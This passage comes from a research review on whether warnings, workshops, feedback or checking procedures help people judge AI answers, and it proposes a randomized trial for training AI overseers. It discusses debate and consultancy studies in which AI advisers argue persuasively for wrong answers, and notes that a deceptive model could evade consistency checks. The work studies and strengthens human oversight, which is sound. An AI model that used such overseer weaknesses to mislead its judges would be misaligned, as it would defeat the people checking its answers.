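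The reasons people gave also suggest that some of them were weighing what the agent had written. After the tutorial, 48% of those who refused the scammer mentioned something about the AI, such as its vague or repetitive replies, compared with 36% after the video. Those who donated to the charity also mentioned the AI more often after the tutorial, for example to say that it had given them enough information. Again, these figures come from small numbers of people.

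Other evidence that trained people are selective is weaker than it seems. People who had done the tutorial followed the hotel agent's suggestions less, but rated it as more truthful and socially responsible. Neither rating measured whether they thought the agent was honest. The "truthful" rating was based on whether people had "enough information to make an informed decision", and the "socially responsible" rating on their attitude to AI persuasion in general.

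People can have good reasons to refuse a charity or choose another hotel, so these choices aren't necessarily mistakes, whereas rejecting a correct answer is. Someone who picks a cheaper hotel over a promoted one, for example, may have made the better choice. The experiment therefore shows whether the tutorial affected responses to legitimate and harmful requests differently, but not whether it improved people's decisions.

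The tutorial also raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but this increase did not explain the resistance. Neither did trust, which fell by about the same amount after the tutorial and the video.

### Comparing the costs and benefits

The table shows how often people accepted each kind of advice or request. The figure for people who had no warning or lesson comes first. For Vicente and Matute, the figures for correct advice cover only the samples that were as hard as those with wrong advice. The d' values are rough because they come from group averages.

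| Study | Wrong or harmful advice accepted | Correct or legitimate advice accepted | d' | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, longer partisan warning | Not tested | 34%, 22% (full reversals) | – | 0% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, non-partisan message | Not tested | Effect of the AI almost unchanged | – | 0% |
| Vicente and Matute, notice of 20% errors | 29%, 13% | 95%, 93% | 2.2, 2.6 | 17% |
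| Vicente and Matute, general warning, experiment 2 | 30%, 17% | 94%, 94% | 2.1, 2.5 | 17% |
| Vicente and Matute, general warning, experiment 3 | 35%, 32% | 97%, 95% | 2.3, 2.1 | 17% |
| Peters and Scharlau, skeptical instruction | 46%, 44% | 86%, 85% | 1.17, 1.19 | 20% |
| *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tutorial | 32%, 26% (scam) | 76%, 69% (charity); 60%, 45% (hotel) | 1.16, 1.14 (scam and charity) | 28% of people met the scam |
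| Puppart and Aru, lesson | 56%, 49% | 81%, 63% | 0.73, 0.37 | 50% |

Acceptance of wrong or harmful advice fell in every study that included such advice, but the studies differed in how acceptance of correct advice changed. The two clear gains in discernment came from experiments with tissue samples, where people could see the right answer for themselves. A third experiment with the same samples did not reproduce these gains.

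Rejecting a wrong answer doesn't always lead people to the right one. The tissue samples had only two possible classifications, so anyone who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right classification. The Estonian students had to find the solution themselves, and they chose the correct answer in only 22 of the 69 cases where they rejected a wrong one. All 69 rejections would have been useful to an overseer who only has to stop wrong answers, but someone who needs the solution would have benefited from only those 22.

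## Do practice, feedback or checking procedures work better than warnings?

The Estonian students who had just read about ChatGPT's weaknesses knew that its solutions might be wrong, but the lesson hadn't taught them how to tell which ones were. Most warnings have the same problem. Someone who doubts the AI's argument about supersonic flight needs a way to check it, such as looking up the history of supersonic airliners, asking the model for the best case against its answer, or starting a new conversation and asking which supersonic aircraft have carried passengers. A check is useful if it tends to give different results for wrong answers than for correct ones.

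People can learn such steps through practice and may later use them without help. An organization can also build a step into its procedures so that overseers take it every time. Either approach can include feedback on people's judgements.

### A workshop for French pupils

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. The class discussed common problems in AI answers, then practiced in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt (the text a user types into a chatbot), predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it and judged the result. If the answer fell short, they rewrote the prompt or continued the conversation.

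Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. They did not know that half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
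| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who took the workshop accepted significantly fewer poor prompts than pupils who did not, while the difference on good prompts could easily be due to chance. Direct tests of whether the workshop improved discernment were inconclusive, though this pattern suggests it did. The workshop's effect on poor prompts did not differ significantly from its effect on good ones. The pupils' average d' for telling poor prompts from good ones was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, but this difference was not significant.

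An overseer usually judges answers rather than prompts. When pupils accepted a suggested prompt, they also judged whether the chatbot's reply was correct. Clerc and colleagues report that workshop pupils did this more accurately, but it is unclear whether the workshop made them better at catching bad replies. According to the paper's text, both groups judged replies to good prompts more accurately than replies to poor ones, and the workshop widened that gap, which would mean that it helped more with good replies. However, the chart shows how often pupils called a reply correct, and on that measure a wider gap would mean that they were better at telling good replies from bad ones. The two groups also judged somewhat different sets of replies, because workshop pupils had rejected more of the poor prompts.

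The workshop's clearest benefit may be in what pupils did once they had doubts. Pupils without the workshop scored about four points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt than when they used it, while workshop pupils scored no lower. This suggests that wrongly rejecting a good prompt does less harm when pupils know how to continue.

Clerc and colleagues could not assign pupils individually, so the timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. The classes may have differed in scientific ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and the researchers excluded 19 more who did not finish all six problems. If less motivated pupils were more likely to miss the test, the workshop would look more effective than it was. A test after two days cannot show whether the habits last.

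### A month of discussing the news with an AI

Practice can fail if people leave most of the reasoning to the AI. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, then discussed them with a chatbot that searched the web and argued for the right answer. After giving their final verdicts, they judged new items without the chatbot.

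Participants' accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with the chatbot. When they had started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations. Before the experiment, the researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged, so following its advice was a good strategy. The experiment therefore does not show whether participants would have noticed a mistake.

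Their accuracy on new items straight after these conversations was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Accuracy on fake items fell by about 26 points, according to the researchers' trend estimate, while accuracy on real items barely changed. Participants therefore became worse at telling real items from fake ones and more inclined to accept what they saw.

The evidence that participants lost a lasting skill is weaker. The better test of this is their accuracy at the start of the final session, two weeks after their previous conversation with the chatbot. They were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first session, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. This result shows no sign of improvement, but it does not establish a decline. Rani and colleagues also had no group that judged the items for a month without AI, so boredom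 or fatigue could explain some of the later errors.

Many participants nevertheless felt they were learning. The researchers classified 18 of the 67 as initially skeptical of the chatbot but gradually more confident in it. One complained in the first session that the chatbot did not cite its sources, but said in the last that it had taught them to compare several credible sources.

The way the chatbot helped may have mattered. Guiding questions were associated with better detection of fake items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), but not during the conversations. This finding is tentative because the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies and did not assign any of them at random. It would fit the Czech study in which people improved by judging texts themselves and then seeing the answer.

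### Practicing against a chatbot that argues for the wrong side

For *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built MindFort, a website where a chatbot puts forward a misconception and presses the user to refute it. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested that daily brushing harms tooth enamel. When the user asked whether this depended on the brush and on how vigorously people used it, the chatbot asked how they could find out.

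The final sample was 61 people, who each completed four lessons on exercise, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. They prepared differently for each lesson: by talking to the chatbot, by reading an essay supporting the truth, by researching and writing refutations, or not at all. They then read a persuasive essay against a true claim. Before and after each step, they rated their certainty about the true claim on a 15-point scale.

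| Preparation | Change in certainty after the misleading essay | Change over the whole lesson |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Chatbot | −0.50 | −1.35 |

People lost significantly less certainty after the essay when they had talked to the chatbot than when they had not prepared. The chatbot's advantage over reading and writing was not significant. The researchers also found no significant difference when they tested all four conditions together or used a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and topics. Over the whole lesson, people lost the least certainty when they prepared by reading, but no two conditions differed significantly.

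Szabó and colleagues say that the chatbot did outperform reading and writing once they adjusted for each person's general susceptibility. To adjust, they subtracted each person's score in the lesson without preparation from that person's other scores. But subtracting the same number from two scores does not change the difference between them, so the new result probably reflects some other step in the analysis, such as which outlying scores they removed.

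Like many inoculation experiments, this one measured whether people resisted persuasion, not whether they could tell good arguments from bad ones, because participants started with correct beliefs and none of the essays gave them a good reason to change their minds. The essays also used the same misconceptions that participants had just practiced refuting.

### Reading the case for both answers

Overseers can consider both sides of a question even when they don't know which is right. Research from the 1980s found that deliberately considering the opposite view reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what you already believe. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether considering the opposite view would help people judge AI answers.

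In the researchers' first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer and then questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot, for as long as they wanted. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

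All participants completed a tutorial of about 18 minutes. It explained that the model was usually but not always right, and suggested ways to question it, such as clearing the conversation and asking again to see whether the model contradicted itself. The experiment therefore comes close to testing what a procedure adds to a warning, although everyone had also learned some checking tactics.

People who read both arguments answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for the others. This difference was not significant, and both groups scored below the model alone, which got 75%. But when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than the others. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

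When the model was right, the researchers found no loss of accuracy among people who read both arguments, but these people gained less confidence in the model's answer. After the conversation, they had roughly tripled the odds they gave to it, while the others had increased them about fivefold. Because the model was usually right, this caution made their stated probabilities less accurate on average. Their Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities are from the truth, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others (lower is better).

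Reading both arguments may have improved discernment, or it may have made people more cautious about everything the model claimed. Better discernment should have made people more selective, so that they moved towards the model's correct answers much more than towards its wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues tested for this and found no significant difference between the groups. The accuracy results are more encouraging, since caution alone would normally lead people to reject more correct answers too.

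Across both groups, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, or 37.5%. Their overall score implies that they accepted about 82% of its correct answers, which gives a d' of about 0.60 and a c of about 0.62. But in 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model in a contradiction, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

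They also reanalyzed a more optimistic experiment from 2022, in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On the factual questions, participants did worse when their conversation went beyond one exchange. Many may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models become able to answer every question their overseers can.

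### Checking the answer online

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions on the same kinds of subject over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave an initial opinion, read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the freelancers knew that it sometimes made mistakes.

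The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. After many hours of research, their final accuracy was about 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer unread. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers scored 73%.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias. People may have found support for one part of GPT-4's answer and taken it as support for the conclusion. This is plausible, but the study did not vary which answer people saw first. The most accessible sources may also be misleading on some of the questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

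Half of the freelancers received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. For a question about translating a sentence into Lojban, the list included looking up the two competing words for crying. Freelancers with these lists were no more accurate overall than those without. During their research, they moved towards wrong answers just as much, but less towards correct ones. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points would help a non-expert, so better lists might have helped.

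Other checking aids have also had uncertain effects. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts that asked people to examine an AI writing assistant's plan before judging its work. People who considered the plan's assumptions judged the work more accurately than people who considered "what if" scenarios. But in one analysis, the prompt about assumptions lowered the odds of an accurate judgement compared with no prompt, so whether this prompt helps is unclear.

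An aid can raise scores by making people less critical. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only its overall recommendation, while others also saw explanations and separate advice based on each type of input. The fuller display raised acceptance of correct advice from 67.8% to 77.4%, but it also raised acceptance of wrong advice from 56.2% to 64.6%. The share of good decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, mainly because most of the advice was right. If half the advice had been wrong and acceptance rates had stayed the same, about 56% of decisions would have been good with either display.

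### What people learn from feedback

Feedback can teach people which adviser to trust without teaching them how to judge an argument. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, among participants who received feedback and disagreed with a consistently wrong adviser, 56% adopted its answer in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Feedback also worked in the third experiment, where the adviser gave only a one-line hint and no argument to assess. Participants adopted 25% of wrong final hints from an adviser that had always been right before, and 6% from one that had always been wrong.

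An adviser's good record can then make its mistakes more persuasive. In that experiment's conversations, participants who had received feedback were more likely to accept a wrong final answer from a previously reliable adviser. The feedback had correctly taught them that the adviser was usually right, but not how to notice when it was wrong. People overseeing an accurate AI model face the same problem.

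Practice with a mix of correct and wrong answers might lead people to pay more attention to the arguments, because they could learn little from the adviser's record about whether an answer was right. The first experiment offers weak evidence for this. Participants whose adviser had been right in two of four conversations accepted 71% of its wrong final answers and about 87% of its correct ones, while those whose adviser had always been right accepted nearly all of both. Each group had only about 40 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

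### Does the skill last, and does it transfer?

The table compares what people practiced or did, and how far the researchers tested it.

| Approach | What people did | Did they learn the truth? | Test without help | Test on new material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerc and colleagues, workshop | Judged answers and improved prompts | Discussed flawed answers in class | Two days later | Different subjects |
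| Rani and colleagues, discussion | Judged news with an accurate chatbot | The chatbot argued for it | Same day and two weeks later | New items of the same kind |
| Szabó and colleagues, MindFort | Refuted misconceptions | They started from a true claim | Immediately | Same misconceptions |
| Recchia and colleagues, both arguments | Compared two cases and questioned the model | Not during the task | None | None |
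| Recchia and colleagues, online research | Looked for evidence | Not during the task | None | None |
| Jones and colleagues, feedback | Judged an adviser's answers | After each answer | Immediately | New question, same adviser |

The workshop has the best evidence of transfer, since pupils practiced on other subjects before working on the science problems. But the pupils used a chatbot in both settings, and Clerc and colleagues did not examine whether pupils could recognize a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. Rani and colleagues tested people over the longest period and found no lasting improvement. Boosters can prolong the effects of inoculation, but none of these experiments tested whether boosters would also prolong the effects of practice in judging AI answers.

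None of the experiments compared practice directly with a warning. The workshop and the comparison of both arguments had more promising results than the Estonian lesson, but the tasks, participants and AI systems all differed. The strongest evidence that a procedure can add to a warning comes from Recchia and colleagues' first study, in which people did better on the model's wrong answers after reading both arguments.

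A procedure like this does not depend on people remembering a lesson, but they have to repeat it for every answer. Participants in that study spent about seven minutes on each question. An overseer who approves hundreds of answers a day could do this for only a few of them, and would first need a way to choose them.

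## How should training for AI overseers be tested?

No published experiment on AI oversight appears to have randomly assigned some judges to a lesson in persuasion tactics and others to no lesson. This includes experiments on AI debate and on consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer. Carro and colleagues divided 507 people among five conditions that differed only in procedure: a single adviser, two kinds of debate test, a group discussion, or a discussion with two language models.

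Several papers call for such research. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests that judges might do better if they knew how AI debaters behave, but does not test this. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes a randomized trial comparing inoculation with lessons that only state facts and with no lesson, but its own evidence is informal classroom observation. *Train Yourself as an LLM* calls for training that fosters discernment as well as resistance.

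### What judges learned in earlier experiments

Some oversight experiments trained their judges, but they trained every judge, so the results cannot show whether the training helped. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people answered questions about short stories they could not read, with help from AI models that could. Thirty workers practiced for a week on 24 questions and saw the correct answer after each one. The researchers kept the 21 whose answers and explanations seemed most reliable, then had them spend an hour or two on a game that teaches people to state their confidence accurately.

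These judges still chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies. In 74% of those mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was arguing for the wrong answer. Only 14% of the mistakes came from believing an adviser who offered no plausible evidence. Knowing the tactics of bad arguments may not help much when an adviser leaves out the passage that refutes its case.

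Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used a similar task with 19 people, most of them student debaters. The judges saw the correct answer after each session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. They learned to ask advisers for longer quotations and to challenge them to disprove the case for the other answer. Another tip was to be wary of AI arguments with few quotations, because the model, GPT-4, was "bad at spin".

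With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges rejected 87% of wrong answers and accepted 74% of correct ones, for a d' of about 1.77. But human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to GPT-4 being much worse at arguing for wrong answers. A training course tested only against a weak arguer could look effective for the same reason.

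### Four groups

A trial of tactic training could randomly assign people to four groups. Three would spend an hour preparing, because lie-detection courses of 20 minutes or less had no detectable effect.

| Group | Preparation |
|---|---|
| Tactic training | A warning that the AI may argue for wrong answers, then a lesson on misleading tactics with refuted examples |
| Placebo lesson | The same warning, then a lesson on the history of AI |
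| Practice with feedback | The same warning, then practice in judging AI answers, with the correct answer after each |
| No training | None |

The placebo lesson is necessary because people may try harder after any lesson, and a bogus lie-detection course once came within two percentage points of a real one. The placebo should be as long and as believable as the real lesson. Researchers can check believability by asking people how much they expect their lesson to help. Because both lessons open with the same warning, comparing the two trained groups would show the effect of teaching the tactics. Comparing the placebo group with the untrained group would show the effect of the warning and any extra effort.

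Researchers should also tell all participants how often the AI is wrong. Otherwise, the practice group would learn this from feedback and might do better for that reason alone. This information can change people's verdicts, but does not always. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), doctors assessed GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions, most of which it had got wrong. Partway through, the researchers told the doctors that it was right only 20% of the time. One doctor's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, and their agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. Nine other doctors, who shared the same questions among them, agreed with the model about 54% of the time before and after. The questions changed at the same point, so these results do not isolate the effect of the information.

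### A test with matched arguments

The test could have 50 questions, each with two possible answers and an AI-written argument for both. Participants would see one argument per question and accept or reject the answer it supports. Different participants would see different arguments on the same question, so the wrong and correct answers would come from equally hard questions. Carro and colleagues already have 100 suitable pairs of true and false statements about little-known technologies, with arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 for each statement.

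About 20% of the arguments should be for wrong answers, because if half are, people who have only become more suspicious can seem to have become better judges. A computer should decide at random for each question whether the argument is for a wrong answer, instead of giving everyone exactly ten wrong answers. Khan and colleagues avoided a fixed split because judges who had agreed with the first few advisers might start to expect a wrong one.

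Using written arguments would make a 50-item test practical. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 after talking to AI advisers. Each task took about 11 minutes, so 50 would take more than nine hours. If a written argument takes two minutes, 50 would take 100 minutes, which researchers could split into two sessions to limit fatigue. The drawback is that people taking the test couldn't question the AI, as real overseers often can.

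Some tactics and subjects should appear only in the test. If the lesson covers invented statistics and false dichotomies, some wrong arguments in the test should depend on a false premise instead, as the supersonic flight argument did. If the lesson's examples come from law and medicine, some test questions should be about physics. Participants should take a second test, with new questions, about a month later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* cites evidence that inoculation against misinformation weakens after about 13 days without a booster.

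### What to measure

Before collecting data, the researchers should publicly register their measures and analysis so they cannot later choose whichever result looks best. The main measure should be discernment (d'), reported with response bias (c) and the percentage of right verdicts. In *How to think about whether misinformation interventions work* (2023), Guay, Berinsky, Pennycook and Rand similarly recommended that misinformation studies measure how well people tell true content from false, because a test with only false headlines cannot show whether belief in true ones fell too.

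It is hard to calculate d' for each person from so few wrong answers. Someone who rejects all ten has a hit rate of 100%, for which the function z is infinite. A statistical model can use everyone's verdicts at once:

z(probability of rejection) = a + b × wrong + g × trained + h × wrong × trained

"Wrong" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and "trained" is 1 for people who had the lesson and 0 for the comparison group. The comparison group's d' is b. The lesson changes d' by h and c by −(g + h/2). A lesson that only made people more suspicious would have a positive g and an h of zero. The model can also allow for differences between people and between questions.

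Tests should ask people who reject an answer to mark the step they think is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* points out that oversight research has focused far more on whether judges reach the right verdict than on whether they find the error. Someone who rejects a wrong answer because it sounds too confident gets the verdict right, but may reject a correct answer for the same reason.

Overseers' accuracy should also be compared with the accuracy of accepting every AI answer. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe OpenTrust, a procedure in which the judge always believes the AI. They argue that when the judge is weak and the AI is strong, OpenTrust would be more accurate than any oversight procedure because current models are mostly truthful, even though it provides no oversight. In the earlier worked example, OpenTrust would score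 80%.

Untrained people may fall short of that. Rahman and colleagues' participants rejected 37% of a single adviser's wrong answers and 16% of its correct ones, a d' of about 0.67. If 20% of the answers were wrong, they would judge about 75% of all answers correctly. To match OpenTrust while still rejecting 16% of the correct answers, they would have to reject 64% of the wrong ones. A lower score may be acceptable where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one, so the researchers should state how they weigh the two kinds of mistake before they see the results.

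Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer to measure how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth:

score difference = ln(p for a true answer) − ln(p for a false answer)

Each p is the probability that the judge gives an answer after the AI has argued for it. This is a reasonable measure of the AI's incentive to be honest, but it does not separate discernment from suspicion. Suppose the judges in the earlier example gave probabilities equal to their acceptance rates. The untrained judge would score 0.59, the judge who was only more suspicious 0.95, and the judge with sharper discernment 1.10. Suspicion alone would therefore produce most of the improvement that sharper discernment does.

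### How many people would it take?

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of wrong answers that people reject. The number of judgements needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The two shares are p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm in either direction to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. Both directions matter because training can do harm. Raees and Papangelis counted seven experiments in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance and five in which it made appropriate reliance worse.

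The formula gives about 385 judgements of wrong answers per group. It assumes that the judgements are independent, but a suspicious person tends to reject many answers. To correct for this, researchers multiply that number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person. If each person judges ten wrong answers and the correlation is 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, and the trial would need about 1,080 judgements, or 108 people, per group.

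Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having each person judge only one question, which also prevents one question from influencing the next. If only 20% of the answers were wrong, however, that design would need 1,925 people per group to collect 385 judgements of wrong answers.

The trial must also show that trained people do not reject many more correct answers. A non-significant difference would not prove that, so the researchers should decide on the largest rise they would tolerate, such as three percentage points, and test whether they can rule out anything larger:

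n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / 0.03²

If people reject 10% of correct answers with or without training, this gives about 1,240 judgements per group. The formula uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only a rise in this rate matters here. Each person judges about 40 correct answers, so the multiplier is 8.8 and the trial needs about 272 people per group. Longer tests would barely reduce this number, because the differences between people would remain. Even if each person judged an unlimited number of correct answers, the trial would need almost 250 people per group.

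| Aim | Independent judgements per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 50% to 60% in rejected wrong answers | 385 | 108 |
| Rule out a rise of more than 3 points, from 10%, in rejected correct answers | about 1,240 | about 272 |
| Detect the matching rise in d', from 1.28 to 1.53 | – | about 270 |

The last row is a rough estimate that assumes a person's verdicts on wrong answers are unrelated to their verdicts on correct ones. Under the same assumption, a trial with 108 people per group would have only about a 43% chance of detecting the rise in d'. Such a trial could easily show that trained people reject more wrong answers without showing whether they had become better at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

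Four groups of 272 make 1,088 people. If a quarter did not return for the second test, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,450 to end up with that many. At the $16.50 an hour that Jones and colleagues paid, the 1,088 who completed everything would cost about $73,000.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If people rejected 16% of correct answers, as Rahman and colleagues' participants did, ruling out a three-point rise would take about 400 people per group. If the lesson actually raised rejections of correct answers from 10% to 11%, ruling it out would take about 640 per group. A pilot study would give better starting figures. For one experiment, Jones and colleagues chose their sample size by running simulations with pilot data.

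### Answers that experts have checked

A trial needs wrong answers that fool non-experts but that experts agree are wrong. *FindTheFlaws* provides five datasets of this kind.

| Dataset | Subject | Size | Arguments for both sides of the same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science, engineering and finance | 95 questions | Yes |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 319 questions | No |
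| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban | 113 questions, 452 arguments | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Advanced biology, chemistry and physics | 191 questions | Yes |
| Python650 | Programming | 648 problems | Yes, for and against each program |

GPQA Diamond Plus is probably the best dataset for testing this training. GPT-4 drafted a flawed solution to each question, and specialists, most of them with doctorates, tried to make the errors subtle enough to mislead a non-expert who could search the internet. They revised 165 of the 198 drafts. The dataset records the step where the first error occurs, so researchers could check whether people had found it.

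Even experts often disagree about what is wrong. For 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of the two reviewing doctors chose the official answer. In the surgery arguments, one reviewer objected to 479 of 2,383 sentences that the other accepted. Trials should use only questions on which the experts agree, because including disputed ones could penalize people for sensible judgments.

Wrong arguments that researchers ask a model to write may also be too easy to reject. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they held. A model could therefore argue more convincingly for a wrong answer it believes than for one it was assigned. The medical dataset is useful here because it includes 255 questions that GPT-4 got wrong without being told to. These answers have no matching correct argument,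 so they would need a separate part of the test.

### When the model changes

The AI-written material in *FindTheFlaws* comes from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far behind current models. People who practiced on it might learn to spot habits that newer models no longer have, such as occasionally backing down, as GPT-4.5 did.

The trial could measure whether the training carries over to other models by training people on one model's arguments and testing them on arguments from both that model and another. The second test, a month later, could add a model released after the training. If d' rose only for the familiar model, the course would need new examples with each release, and course staff would have to check again which signs are more common in wrong answers. They could keep the same questions and expert solutions and have a current model write new arguments, so experts would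 need to check only the arguments.
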